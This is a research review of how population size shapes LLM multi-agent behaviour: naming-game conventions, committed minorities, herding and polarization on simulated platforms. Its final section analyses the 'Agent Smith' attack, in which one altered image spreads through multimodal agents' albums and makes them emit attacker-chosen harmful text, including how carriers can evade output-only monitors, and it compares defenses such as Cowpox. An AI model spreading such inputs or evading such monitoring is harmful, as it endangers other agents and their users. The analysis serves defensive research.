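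The population size above which the strong word always wins ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In the simple formula this size is proportional to 1/c², so a 5,000-fold difference in size requires only about a 70-fold difference in the push. The formula also suggests that "always" depends partly on the number of runs. With c = 0.184, the weak word's chance of winning drops below one in a thousand at about 280 agents and below one in a million at about 670. An operator who can tolerate one wrong outcome in a thousand deployments would therefore set a lower threshold than one who can't.

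In most cases, then, a small test at least identifies the likelier winner. Llama with "straight" and "gay" is an exception. The reversal towards "gay" appears only with six or more agents, so a test with five would have indicated the wrong winner.

Population size matters because it affects how quickly early agreements become permanent. If two agents meet only each other and choose the same word in their first encounter, they will almost certainly keep using it. Their first choices then decide the outcome, so the convention reflects their individual bias. In a larger population, an agent's next partner probably comes from a different early encounter and may use the other word. Agents then go through a series of matches and mismatches, and how they react to that mixed history affects the outcome more than their first choice does.

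The time to consensus also depends on population size, N. Small populations settle on one of the words within a few rounds. At intermediate sizes, some runs still settle early while others stay mixed for a long time, and the most common time to consensus grows with the logarithm of N. In larger populations, runs that end on the weak word take longer than runs that end on the strong one, and at the largest sizes the weak word no longer wins. Tanaka's naming agents, which had no bias towards any label, needed about N rounds.

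### The rate equation and its basins

To describe very large populations, Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation for x_k, the fraction of agents in memory state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term removes the agents that leave state k when an encounter changes their memory. The double sum adds the agents that enter state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and the encounter moves the first agent into state k with probability P_k(i, j), which comes from the stored table. If the first agent picks "African" with probability 80% and its partner with probability 60%, both choose it 48% of the time, only the first agent 32%, only the partner 12% and neither 8%. Each outcome leads to a different new memory.

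The equation has no random element, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path to the same result. The starting mixes that lead to one final state form its basin of attraction. In a group of 10, one encounter can change the memories of a fifth of the population, and a few chance encounters can move the group into the other basin. In a group of 10,000, one encounter affects 0.02% of the agents, and the population stays close to the path the equation predicts.

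Full agreement on either word is a resting point of the equation, provided that agents who remember only that word never choose the other. Whether the population returns to this point after a small disturbance depends on the largest eigenvalue λ of the linearized equation. A few dissenters become fewer if λ is negative and multiply if it is positive. The eigenvalues that Flint and colleagues list in the preprint fall mostly into three groups:

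| Stable under small disturbances | Behavior of a large population | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the strong word only | Abandons the weak word after a slight disturbance | Llama, "White" and "African" |
| Agreement on either word | Keeps whichever word it has agreed on; empty memories lead to the strong word | GPT-4o and Phi-4, all eleven pairs |
| Neither | Remains mixed | Llama, "less" and "more" |

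For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the strong word is therefore certain to win only when the population starts fresh. A large population whose members already remember the weak word would keep it. Developers who copy the memories of a small group into many new agents could establish a convention that a large population would never have reached on its own.

Large Llama populations fail to agree on "less" or "more" because agreement on either word is unstable. Whenever one word comes close to winning, the remaining uses of the other word lead agents to use that word more often, and the population drifts back to a mixture. Small populations can still agree, because chance sometimes brings all their members to the same word. This becomes less likely as N grows, and beyond a certain size the share of runs that reach consensus falls. An agent here sees five encounters at any N, so the cause differs from that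 in groups that read a list of opinions, where the majority force weakens as the group grows.

Large Llama populations also fail to agree on "old" and "young", but this failure is harder to explain. The eigenvalues are positive for one word and practically zero for the other, and a zero means that the linear calculation does not show whether dissent grows or shrinks. The eigenvalues follow the same pattern for "husband" and "wife", yet Llama populations agreed on that pair in every run, so the eigenvalues alone do not explain the failure. For Qwen, size had the opposite effect on "husband" and "wife", where only small populations sometimes failed to agree.

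### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether committed agents could overturn an established convention. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with one letter, Q or M, and then added agents committed to the other. The populations had 24 agents, or 48 for Llama 3 70B. The population remained mixed unless the share of committed agents exceeded a critical level, in which case every agent adopted the new letter.

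The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Replacing the strong letter took more committed agents than replacing the weak one, which Llama 3.1 70B populations gave up without any committed agents. In theoretical models, the critical share is between 10% and 40%, and laboratory experiments with people suggest about 25%. The figures for the language models depend partly on the procedure. For most models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, and the Llama 3 70B agents remembered only three encounters instead of five.

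These experiments do not show how the critical number of committed agents grows with the population, but the rate equation suggests that it depends on whether agreement on the old word is stable. If it is stable, the number has to grow in proportion to N, as it does among majority followers. If it is unstable, a single committed agent should be enough at any N, because dissent grows on its own. Llama's agreement on "White" is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 0.433 per encounter. Since an agent has two encounters per round on average, dissent grows by a factor of about 2.4 each round. One dissenter would need roughly 8 rounds to convert a population of 1,000 and 16 rounds to convert a million. Nobody has tested this with language models at such sizes, but the calculation gives operators a reason to check whether a convention is stable before relying on population size to protect it.

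### How far the results extend

Flint and colleagues found the same broad pattern with equal rewards and penalties, other memory lengths and other temperatures. In one variant, agents also gave a short reason for their choice, which their partners could remember. Neutral agents still produced a collective bias that grew with N. These runs took more compute and covered a smaller range of population sizes, and it is not yet known whether reversals also occur in them.

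The restriction to two words comes partly from the method. With ten words, an encounter has 100 possible outcomes, so a memory of five encounters has ten billion possible contents, far too many to store in a table. Larger vocabularies still require either direct runs, which Ashery and colleagues took only as far as 200 agents, or a way to estimate most of the table from a sample.

All agents in a population ran on the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Extending the method to a population with two models is feasible because it would need only two tables. The outcome is hard to guess, since the models disagree over "her" and "his". Giving agents lasting neighbors would be a bigger change, because different parts of a network could settle on different words, and an equation that tracks only the overall fractions could not represent this.

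The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt required them to name a word before giving any reason, so researchers could read the probabilities directly from the model's scores. Many current agents reason at length before they act, and their choice depends on what they have just written. Researchers could still build a table for these agents by sampling many complete answers for each memory state, but this would take far more computation and introduce sampling errors. Such an agent might also infer from its changing partners that it is playing against a crowd, and choose differently.

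## Herding and polarization in simulated social networks

In the naming game, pairs of agents meet at random. On a social media platform, agents choose whom to follow and a ranking program selects much of what they read, so the pattern of contact changes while the simulation runs. Researchers build such artificial platforms mainly to study human users, and they look especially for herding and polarization. Herding means copying the visible choices of others instead of judging for oneself. Polarization means that opinions move towards extremes or into opposed camps. The simulations are often very large, up to the billion agents of *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), but few studies compare populations of different sizes.

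### How a simulated platform works

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that imitates either X (formerly Twitter) or Reddit with up to a million agents. Most of the agents run on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each agent has a profile with a name, a short biography and some interests. Some profiles use details from real accounts, and a language model generated the rest from a randomly drawn age, personality type and profession. A database stores all posts, comments, votes and follower links.

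At each time step, which usually stands for three minutes, the software activates some of the agents. Every agent has a set probability of being active for each hour of the day. An active agent receives a few posts, along with its profile and a memory of what it has seen and done. It then gives a reason and picks an action, such as liking, reposting, commenting, following the author or doing nothing. The software records the action in the database, where it can affect what other agents see.

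The number of agents, N, overstates how many took part, because each agent is active only some of the time. In the largest run, which lasted 60 steps, each of 196 popular "core" accounts had a 10% chance of being active at each step, and each of a million ordinary agents had a 1% chance. Ordinary agents therefore acted 0.6 times on average. About 55% of them (0.99^60) never acted, and few of the rest could have reacted to a reply.

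The recommender, the program that selects the posts, works differently on the two platforms. On the imitation of X, some posts come from accounts that the agent follows, and the most-liked come first. Others come from strangers, and the recommender ranks these by

score = R × F × S,

where R falls with the age of the post, F depends on the author's number of followers and S measures how similar the post is to the reader's profile and recent activity. F is 1 for authors with fewer than a thousand followers and 2 for an author with a million. A post by the famous author therefore needs only half the similarity to reach the same rank.

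For herding and polarization, a recommender is part of the network because a follower link matters only if the follower reads the posts, and a recommended post creates a temporary one-way link between strangers. A recommender that shows everyone the same popular posts links a few authors to the whole population, whereas one that matches posts to interests links similar agents to each other.

The distribution of attention affects how well a large population is protected against chance. Suppose agents hold opinions of +1 or −1 at random, and agent j writes a share p_j of everything the population reads. The average opinion that readers encounter then has a variance of Σ p_j². If all N agents get equal attention, the variance is 1/N, as in the coin-toss example. If ten accounts share all the attention equally, it is 1/10, and the typical fluctuation is 32% whether the population has a thousand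 members or a million.

### Simulated and real cascades

Yang and colleagues tested the simulator by reconstructing how 198 real Twitter posts spread, each among 100 to 700 users. The agents received those users' profiles, follower links, earlier posts and activity patterns, and the simulation covered the first 150 minutes after the original post. The typical error was about 30% of the real final value. The simulation showed no consistent bias in the number of users who spread a post or in the largest number at any one distance from the source, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suspect that their recommender handles accounts in the middle of such chains poorly.

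They also ran 28 of the cascades without the recommender. Most ended early, after one popular account had reached its own followers. Only some entertainment topics spread well without it, because many of their fans follow one another. In these simulations, the follower graph alone was usually not enough to spread a post through the population.

In the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues compared four true news items with four invented ones on the same subjects. In every pair, the agents wrote more posts resembling the false item than the true one. The false items also made more startling claims and ended in hashtags, which the true ones lacked, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to falsehood. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in a smaller population, so it provides no evidence about the effect of scale.

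### Copying a visible vote

The herding experiment followed a 2013 study in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen online comments an artificial first vote. Yang and colleagues used 3,600 agents and real comments from 17 Reddit communities. Some comments started with one like, some with one dislike and some with neither. The agents could see the scores and added their own likes and dislikes over 40 steps.

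Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people. Comments that started with a dislike ended with significantly higher scores among people than among agents. People apparently tended to correct an undeserved dislike, while agents added to it or held back their likes.

The experiment mainly captures how the first readers of a post react. About 360 agents were active per step and each read one post, or about 14,400 readings over the whole run. The software published 200 posts per step, or 8,000 in total, so an average post had fewer than two readers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a long series of agents would keep adding to the first dislike.

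A simple model indicates what to expect. Suppose that each reader votes up with probability

(1 − c)q + cs,

where q is the probability of voting up without any influence, s is the share of upvotes so far and c is the weight of copying. An artificial first vote distorts s, and the distortion shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−c)), where n is the number of votes.

| Weight of copying, c | Distortion left after 100 votes | After 10,000 votes |
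|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 41% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

More votes thus weaken the effect of the first vote, unless readers only copy. Readers who amplify the majority they see, as agents with a majority force above 1 do, could instead lock in the first vote. Both effects depend on the number of votes per post, which rises when the population grows and the number of posts stays the same. If posts increase in proportion to agents, copying should work exactly as before.

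### What changed between runs of different sizes

Yang and colleagues tested how population size affects herding by running simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. The posts were false statements, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta", and some started with a like and some with a dislike. GPT-4o rated how strongly each comment disagreed with the post, from 1 to 10.

With 100 agents, the first vote made no visible difference. In the larger runs, comments showed significantly more disagreement under posts with an initial dislike than under other posts, while an initial like had no effect. Overall disagreement was also higher in these runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding gets stronger as the number of agents increases, and that large groups guide their members towards correcting errors.

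However, the number of posts grew along with the number of agents, and so did the pool of top-ranked posts from which each active agent read a random five. The last two rows of this table follow from the settings and counts that Yang and colleagues list.

| | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 219 | 2,191 | 21,919 |
| Posts in the recommender's pool | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
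| New comments per step | 14 | 129 | 1,393 |
| Readings per post, whole run | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Comments per post, whole run | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The average post had as many readers and comments in the smallest run as in the largest, so each agent saw much the same thing at every population size. Under these conditions, the model of copying predicts no change as the population grows.

The measurement did become more precise as the runs grew. The smallest run produced about 420 comments, or 140 for each of the three groups of posts if they attracted equal numbers, and the largest produced about 14,000 per group. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points (an assumption, but plausible on a ten-point scale), the 95% margin of error for a group average is about 0.5 points in the smallest run and 0.05 in the largest. A difference of 0.3 points between groups would be too small to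 detect in the smallest run but obvious in the largest, so the herd effect may well have been present in the smaller runs too.

This sampling error does not as easily explain the overall rise in disagreement. The runs used different agents and different numbers of false statements, and some statements are easier to recognize as false than others. Repeated small runs with different draws of posts and agents would show whether these differences are enough to explain the rise.

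The ranking also makes it hard to attribute the result to copying alone. On the imitation of Reddit, a post's rank depends on its "hot score",

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of publication in seconds and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. For a post from 2024, the time term is about 13,000 if upvotes lead, zero if the votes are even and −13,000 if downvotes lead. Going from one net upvote to a thousand adds only 3. Taken literally, the formula places any post with an initial like above all the untouched posts, and any post with an initial dislike below them. The first vote therefore changed who would see a post as well as what they would see next to it. The comparison with people avoids this problem because the artificial votes there went to comments, while the recommender ranked posts.

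Yang and colleagues also varied the number of agents in their simulation of X. They asked the same 196 core users for advice on a dilemma in populations of 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents. The advice became more diverse when the population grew to 10,196, and a language model rated it more helpful with each increase. But the core users were real accounts with many followers, while all the added agents were invented ordinary users, who made up 98% of the 10,196. Posts from this new kind of user could have made the advice more diverse even if population size had no effect. Adding 10,000 agents copied from the core users would have been a cleaner test of size, though a less realistic one.

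### Like-minded contact and the model's own leaning

The dilemma concerned Helen, a successful author of westerns who is considering a more ambitious novel that might fail. A separate polarization experiment used only the core users. The prompt gave these agents cautious views at the start, and they then gave advice every ten steps over 80 steps. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the agent's first one. The advice became increasingly cautious, especially when the agents ran on a version of the model without safety guardrails, where they often used phrases such as "always better".

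Here polarization means that the whole group shifts further in the direction it already leaned. The experiment compares later answers only with earlier ones, so it cannot separate the influence of other agents from the effect of being asked the same question repeatedly. For the larger populations, Yang and colleagues report results on diversity and helpfulness, which do not show whether the shift grows with population size.

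In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how agents divide into opposed camps. They gave each of 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents a position on a five-point left-to-right scale, with 40% starting in the middle. In each round, an agent decided whether to keep talking to a contact. If it declined, the software assigned it a random new partner. The agent then wrote a message to persuade its partner, and every agent updated its position after reading its contacts' messages.

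Piao and colleagues tested three issues, and the share of neutral agents fell on each, to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on a ban on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents increasingly talked to others on their own side, and these conversations eventually made up between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total. The split depended on agents choosing whom they talked to. When the researchers replaced the network the agents had built with a random or unchanging one, a single side came to dominate.

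The side agents moved to partly reflected the underlying model. In a separate test, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion, so that neither had a reason to change. Right-leaning agents still occasionally switched to the left after one exchange, while left-leaning agents did not switch to the right. In the full simulation, the left-leaning camp was larger on every issue. The two camps became balanced once agents had to check their messages and new opinions against their earlier position and redo any that were inconsistent.

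In this design, the population size N should hardly affect how easily agents find like-minded partners. If half the population shares an agent's views and the agent rejects everyone else, it needs two attempts on average to find a partner, whether there are 100 agents or a million. But a recommender that searches all posts for the closest matches could find much closer ones on a larger platform. Suppose M posts are spread evenly over an opinion scale from −1 to 1 and a reader in the middle sees the five nearest. Those posts lie within a distance of 5/M, which is 0.5 for 10 posts and 0.005 for 1,000.

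This effect is probably weaker in practice. Real recommenders compare posts along many dimensions, and with ten independent dimensions, a hundredfold increase in posts shortens the distance by only 37%. Recommenders also match posts more by topic than by opinion, so they can match supporters of gun control with opponents because both write about guns.

Each agent has the model's own leaning individually, so the leaning should be as strong in a population of a million as in one of a hundred. But its effect on the outcome becomes more reliable as the population grows, as it did for the strong word in the naming game. The pull towards agreement with others weakened in larger populations only for some models. If long lists of opinions cause this weakening, as Itkin's results suggest, it should not occur on a platform where the feed has a fixed length.

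Piao and colleagues also tried to reverse the split on party allegiance after 35 rounds. Restricting agents to messages from moderate opponents reduced polarization by only about 2%. Telling them to be open-minded reduced it by 11.8%, and neutral messages from influential accounts reduced it by 8.8%. A random network from the start prevents the split into two camps, so network structure seems to matter most while opinions are still forming. Their polarization measure is not ideal here because it averages each agent's distance from neutral, so a population that all agreed at one extreme would get the highest possible value.

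Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, ran a much larger related project, *AgentSociety*. It simulated the social lives of more than 10,000 agents, with 5 million interactions among them and with their environment, and used polarization as one of four test cases. They report that the outcomes agree with experiments on people. The agents averaged about 500 interactions each, making them far more active than the million agents in OASIS. The simulation shows that polarization can occur among 10,000 agents, but not that it requires so many.

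### Changing the feed

Studies can isolate the effect of the recommender by keeping the agents the same and changing what they read. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 agents with profiles from a survey of American voters. Each feed contained ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from strangers, chosen mostly for their popularity. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly selected agent could post about a news item, repost something or follow another user.

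On average, 92% of follower links connected agents on the same political side. The most popular tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would adopt.

| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Reposts of the most-reposted post | Effect on partisan division |
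|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | 243 | – |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 | None on follower links; partisans gained influence |
| Less weight for popular posts | 132 | 121 | None measurable |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | 181 | Little |
| More posts with empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | 87% of links on the same side; partisans lost influence |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Little |
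| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. That conclusion is too strong for the original version of the simulation, where popularity determined half of every feed. The version with chronological feeds is a fairer test. Partisan division persisted in it, so the agents' own choices of whom to follow seem sufficient to cause that division. But attention became much more equal, so ranking had caused a large part of the concentration by showing popular posts to more readers, who reposted them and made them more popular still.

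Hiding repost and follower counts had a modest effect, which suggests that exposure alone can make a post popular and that this feedback does not require agents to copy visible numbers. Without the counts, agents reposted more often (in 59% of steps instead of 53%) and the most popular post lost some of its lead, but influence remained highly concentrated.

In theory, recommender feedback becomes stronger as the number of agents, N, grows. The average agent in this simulation had about seven followers, and that number need not rise with the population, because each agent can follow only so many others. An account that the recommender shows to everyone, however, has an audience of N, so the advantage of the most visible accounts over the average one grows in proportion to the population. There is no direct test of this prediction. Each run with 500 agents took several hours, which limited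 how many settings Larooij and Törnberg could explore.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a larger study by a team that includes researchers at Meta, also suggests that rank matters. It used the OASIS software with 13,835 agents to compare three ways of getting users to engage with verified news. Moving news to a prominent position in the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching celebrities' names to it. The results for added news matched the direction of those from an experiment with people and showed a similar effect per unit of exposure. The number of agents was the same throughout, so this study, too, provides evidence about the feed but not about population size.

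### Does polarization need a large population?

These studies find polarization in large populations but mostly do not show that it depends on population size. Psychologists first measured how like-minded groups shift towards extremes in discussions among a handful of people. Piao and colleagues used only 100 agents for their experiments on individual traits, and polarization still rose with the share of agents that preferred like-minded contacts or interpreted messages to fit their views. Two completely separate camps, in which every agent has seven contacts on its own side, require only 16 agents.

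Other recent work mostly varies factors besides the number of agents. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025) compares three network structures and finds that the simulations reproduce polarization. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) keeps a conventional platform fixed and varies the mix of personalities, while *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how much the outcome depends on the way researchers write the agents' profiles. If a different set of profiles can change the amount of polarization, adding agents with new profiles changes both the size of the population and another factor that can affect polarization.

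Some effects need a large population only to be measurable. One example is the correlation of 0.11 between partisanship and number of followers. Its standard error is roughly 1/√N, or 0.04 for 500 agents and 0.14 for 50. A single run with 50 agents would usually miss a correlation of that size, and researchers who then found it with 500 might wrongly conclude that scale had produced it.

A fairly short set of additional runs could test whether sample size explains the apparent scale effect in the herding experiment on false statements. A hundred separate runs with 100 agents, each with a different selection of posts and agents, would yield about as many comments as one run with 10,000. Based on the times that Yang and colleagues list, the small runs would take about 17 hours in total on their four graphics processors, compared with 7.5 hours for the large one. If the small populations together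 showed the same response to an initial dislike as the large one, the apparent scale effect would be due to sample size.

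## How one adversarial input spreads through a population

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model misbehave. Unlike a post on a simulated platform, it can spread without agents liking it or finding it relevant. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put an altered image into the memory of one of 256 agents and let the agents chat. Within 24 rounds, nearly all of them were producing harmful text.

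The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that processes both images and text. Each one played a character with a name, a personality and a hobby, remembered its last three exchanges and kept an album of up to ten images. In each round, the software randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a short plan, and a retrieval module (a separate program that matches text to images) picked the image from the questioner's album that best fitted the plan. The questioner then asked about this image, and the answerer replied and added the image to its own album. Once an album was full, each new image replaced the oldest.

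The retrieval module selected the altered image almost regardless of the plan, and a model that received it tended to output a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker. Selecting the image is enough to pass it on, so an agent with the image in its album can be a carrier without producing any harmful text.

### The infection equation

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The transmission probability λ is the chance that a carrier acting as questioner passes the image to a clean partner, and the recovery probability γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in one round. Gu and colleagues treat both as constants and write β for λ.

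A pair produces a new carrier if the questioner has the image, the answerer does not, and transmission succeeds. This happens with probability λc(1 − c). There is one pair for every two agents, so the share of carriers rises by λc(1 − c)/2 per round, while recovery lowers it by γc. In a population large enough for chance to average out,

dc/dt = λc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Epidemiologists use an equation of the same form for infections that leave no immunity. While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1 and their number grows at a rate of λ/2 − γ, which is positive only if

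λ > 2γ.

Put differently, a carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and passes it on λ/2 times per round, so it creates λ/(2γ) new carriers before it recovers. The infection spreads if this number is above one. Growth stops when so many agents already have the image that new infections only replace recoveries. Setting dc/dt to zero gives the long-run share,

c = 1 − 2γ/λ.

With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a carrier creates four others on average, and the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. A population that starts with 90% carriers falls to the same level. If a carrier produces harmful text in 95% of rounds, about 71% of all agents will produce it in any given round once the share has leveled off.

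Neither the threshold nor the long-run share depends on the population size N. Each agent talks to one partner per round at any N, and early in an outbreak nearly every partner is uninfected.

### Time to saturation

Population size does affect how long the infection takes. Starting from a single carrier, the time to reach a share C is

T = 2/(λ − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(C(λ − 2γ)/(λ − 2γ − λC))],

and only ln N depends on the number of agents. With perfect transmission and no recovery (λ = 1, γ = 0), reaching 90% takes about 32 rounds in a population of a million and 46 in a population of a billion. The difference is 2 ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds. It is closer to 17 if carriers multiply once per round, by a factor of 1.5, instead of continuously. By comparison, an attacker who had to compromise agents one at a time, at one per round, would need a billion rounds instead of a million. When Gu and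 colleagues simulated such an attack on 256 agents, it had reached only an eighth of them after 32 rounds.

The infection started from a single carrier in the runs with 256 and 1,024 agents, and it took slightly longer to spread in the larger population. Gu and colleagues then tested populations of 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents. In the largest, nearly all agents were producing the harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds.

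The million-agent run is weaker evidence for the logarithmic law than it appears. To save computation, Gu and colleagues gave the image to 1,024 agents at the start, and to 128 and 16 agents in the two smaller populations. All three populations therefore began with the same share of carriers, one in 1,024, and had almost the same share of misbehaving agents after 22 rounds (95.0%, 96.0% and 96.2%). This confirms that the course of an infection depends on the share of agents infected and not on N, but it does not measure the delay caused by starting from one agent in a million. According to the equation, growing from one carrier to 1,024 would have taken another 14 to 17 rounds. Skipping those rounds saved considerable computation, since 32 rounds with a million agents kept eight high-end graphics processors busy for nearly a month.

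### Chance extinction

The equation ignores luck, which matters while there are only a few carriers. A lone carrier may lose the image before passing it on, even when λ is well above 2γ. Suppose that transmission and recovery occur at random moments, at rates of λ/2 = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. The next event is then a recovery with a probability of 20% and a transmission with a probability of 80%. After a transmission there are two carriers, and the infection dies out only if the lines descending from both do. The probability q that it dies out therefore satisfies

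q = 0.2 + 0.8q²,

which gives q = 0.25, or 2γ/λ in general. About one outbreak in four would end by itself. This is a continuous-time approximation, and the figure drops to about one in six if a carrier can pass on the image and lose it in the same round.

A developer who ran one test with a single carrier could wrongly conclude that the system was safe. With five independent tests, the chance that all of them would miss the problem is only about one in a thousand.

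An infection is practically as likely to die out early among 100 agents as among a million. But a larger population has more chances to catch one. If each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of picking up the image from outside, and a quarter of these infections die out early, an infection takes hold in about 4% of populations of 50 and 99.9% of populations of 10,000.

Population size has an even stronger effect on how long an established infection lasts. The number of carriers fluctuates around its long-run value, and if it ever hits zero, the infection is over. As with metastable opinions, the expected time until that happens grows roughly as e^(NΔ), here with

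Δ = ln R − 1 + 1/R and R = λ/(2γ).

The table uses a weak infection with λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.1, so R = 1.25 and the long-run share is 20%.

| Number of agents | Average number of carriers | Typical fluctuation | Exponential factor in the expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 200 | 40 | 13 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 28 | 10 billion |

Chance can easily eliminate all ten carriers in a population of 50 agents, but the same infection would in practice never disappear by itself among 1,000. The main scale effect here is that an infection that dies out in a small test can persist in a large deployment with the same λ and γ.

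The runs with language models provide little evidence about how often outbreaks die out. In the simpler version of the chats, four variants of the image each infected exactly 23.05% of the 256 agents after 8 rounds and 93.75% after 16. Independent random pairings would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so the runs probably reused one sequence of pairings. If so, repeating them could not show how often an unlucky sequence ends an outbreak.

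### How the album changes the numbers

A constant recovery probability also poorly describes an album that discards its oldest image. A carrier loses the altered image only after receiving ten others, which takes about 20 rounds because it receives images only as the answerer, its role half the time. If the retrieval module always picks the altered image, the first carrier fails to pass it on only when it is the answerer ten times in a row, a chance of one in 1,024, far below one in four. Early extinction is realistic mainly when agents have short memories or the image transmits poorly.

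Over those 20 rounds, a carrier asks about ten questions, so it creates about 10λ new carriers early on, where λ is the transmission probability. For an album of B images, the input spreads if λ > 1/B, which is the same as λ > 2γ with γ = 1/(2B). With ten images, λ would have to fall below 10% to stop the spread.

When Gu and colleagues reduced the album from ten images to two, the share of agents misbehaving after 16 rounds fell from 78–90% to 44–56%, but the infection still reached 90% of agents at around round 23. The equation with γ = 0.25, the average rate for an album of two, gives a long-run share of at most 50%. It can greatly underestimate how many agents end up infected because carriers surrounded by other carriers keep receiving fresh copies, so hardly any of them recover once the image is common. The threshold is still right, since fresh copies are rare at the start.

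### When carriers show no symptoms

Some attacks failed, mostly when the image was only weakly altered and the agents gave long, varied replies. In one example, harmful text spread very slowly. In another, its share rose and then suddenly dropped, and in a third it stayed low throughout. In all three, the image kept moving between albums at a high rate, but the agents carrying it no longer reliably produced the attacker's sentence, possibly because their conversations had drifted away from the kind in which the image worked.

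Part of the attacks' failure came from strict scoring. Gu and colleagues counted only exact copies of the sentence, but some carriers replaced a few words or added an irrelevant remark. Under a looser measure of similarity, the attacks did more damage than the counts suggest.

An agent can carry the image without showing symptoms, so a monitor that reads only the agents' outputs can miss an infection. A small test is especially likely to miss it if symptoms are rare. Checking the agents' albums directly would show about the same share of carriers in a small population as in a large one.

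### Defenses that meet the threshold, and one that bypasses it

Gu and colleagues used the threshold as a criterion for defenses. Any measure that brings λ down to 2γ or less makes the infection die out, whatever the size of the population. They left open how to design such a measure. A defense that barely meets the criterion is not much use, because the infection then declines very slowly. If half the agents start as carriers, with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, about 8% are still carriers after 100 rounds. Raising γ to 0.2 reduces that to 0.0015%.

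Since λ cannot exceed 1, a defense that cleans more than half of all carriers in every round works against any image. If only a share v of the population is protected, so that those agents can neither catch nor pass on the image, the image still dies out when λ(1 − v) ≤ 2γ. With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, at least 75% of agents need this protection, which is difficult to arrange when they have many owners.

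*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making the protection contagious too. A few defender agents use a language model to check for harmful text. When a defender finds some, it replaces the suspicious image with a harmless one that retrieval modules rank even higher. Other agents then pick and pass on this "cure" instead of the harmful image.

If s is the share of cured agents, the infection equation becomes

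dc/dt = ½c[λ(1 − c − s) − (ε − η)s],

where ε is the chance that a cured questioner converts a carrier, and η is the chance that a carrier reinfects a cured agent. Wu and colleagues show that the infection disappears if ε is greater than η, assuming that agents do not lose images by themselves. This can work even when λ is far above 2γ. However, s is zero until the harmful image reaches a defender, so the infection initially spreads as if there were no defense.

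*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a defense that every agent runs before talking to other agents. The agent privately simulates a few conversations, playing several different characters. Normally, different characters pick different images and write different things. If they all pick the same image and write much the same text, the agent treats itself as infected. If its behavior has just changed abruptly, it deletes the latest image. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits its album of images in half and tests each part until at most three suspect images remain, then deletes them.

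| | Cowpox | Foresight-guided purification |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that run the defense | 4 of 128 | All 128 |
| Infected at least once | 84–92% by round 32 | At most 5.5% |
| Highest share infected at one time | 55–78% | At most 3.1% |
| Cost in computing | Checks and cure-making on a few agents | Twice the time of a version with one character |
| Cost in content | A few cure images dominate conversations | 19% of harmless images lost in a test with mostly infected agents |

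The results come from separate experiments, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the difference in the number of infections is large. Cowpox cures a population after most of it has been infected. By round 50, no more than about 3% of agents were still misbehaving, compared with 94–99% without a defense. The cure comes too late if even a brief infection can do lasting damage, such as when agents can spend money or delete files.

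#### Cowpox in larger populations

When Wu and colleagues increased the population from 128 to 512 agents but kept the number of defenders at four, the infection peaked later and at a higher level. A simple calculation suggests why. On average, about a fifth of the population has caught the image by the time it reaches the first of the four defenders, whatever the population size N. The cure then has to spread from that one agent, which takes about 2 ln N rounds even with perfect transmission, or about 10 rounds for 128 agents and 28 for a million. The infection needs only about 7 rounds to grow from a fifth of the population to 90%. Four defenders among a million agents could therefore cure the population eventually, but nearly every agent would be infected first.

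Keeping defenders at 3% of the population should remove this disadvantage, because the image would then reach a defender after about 32 infections, however large the population. In the 128-agent system, increasing the number of defenders from one to 16 reduced the peak from nearly 100% to about 40%.

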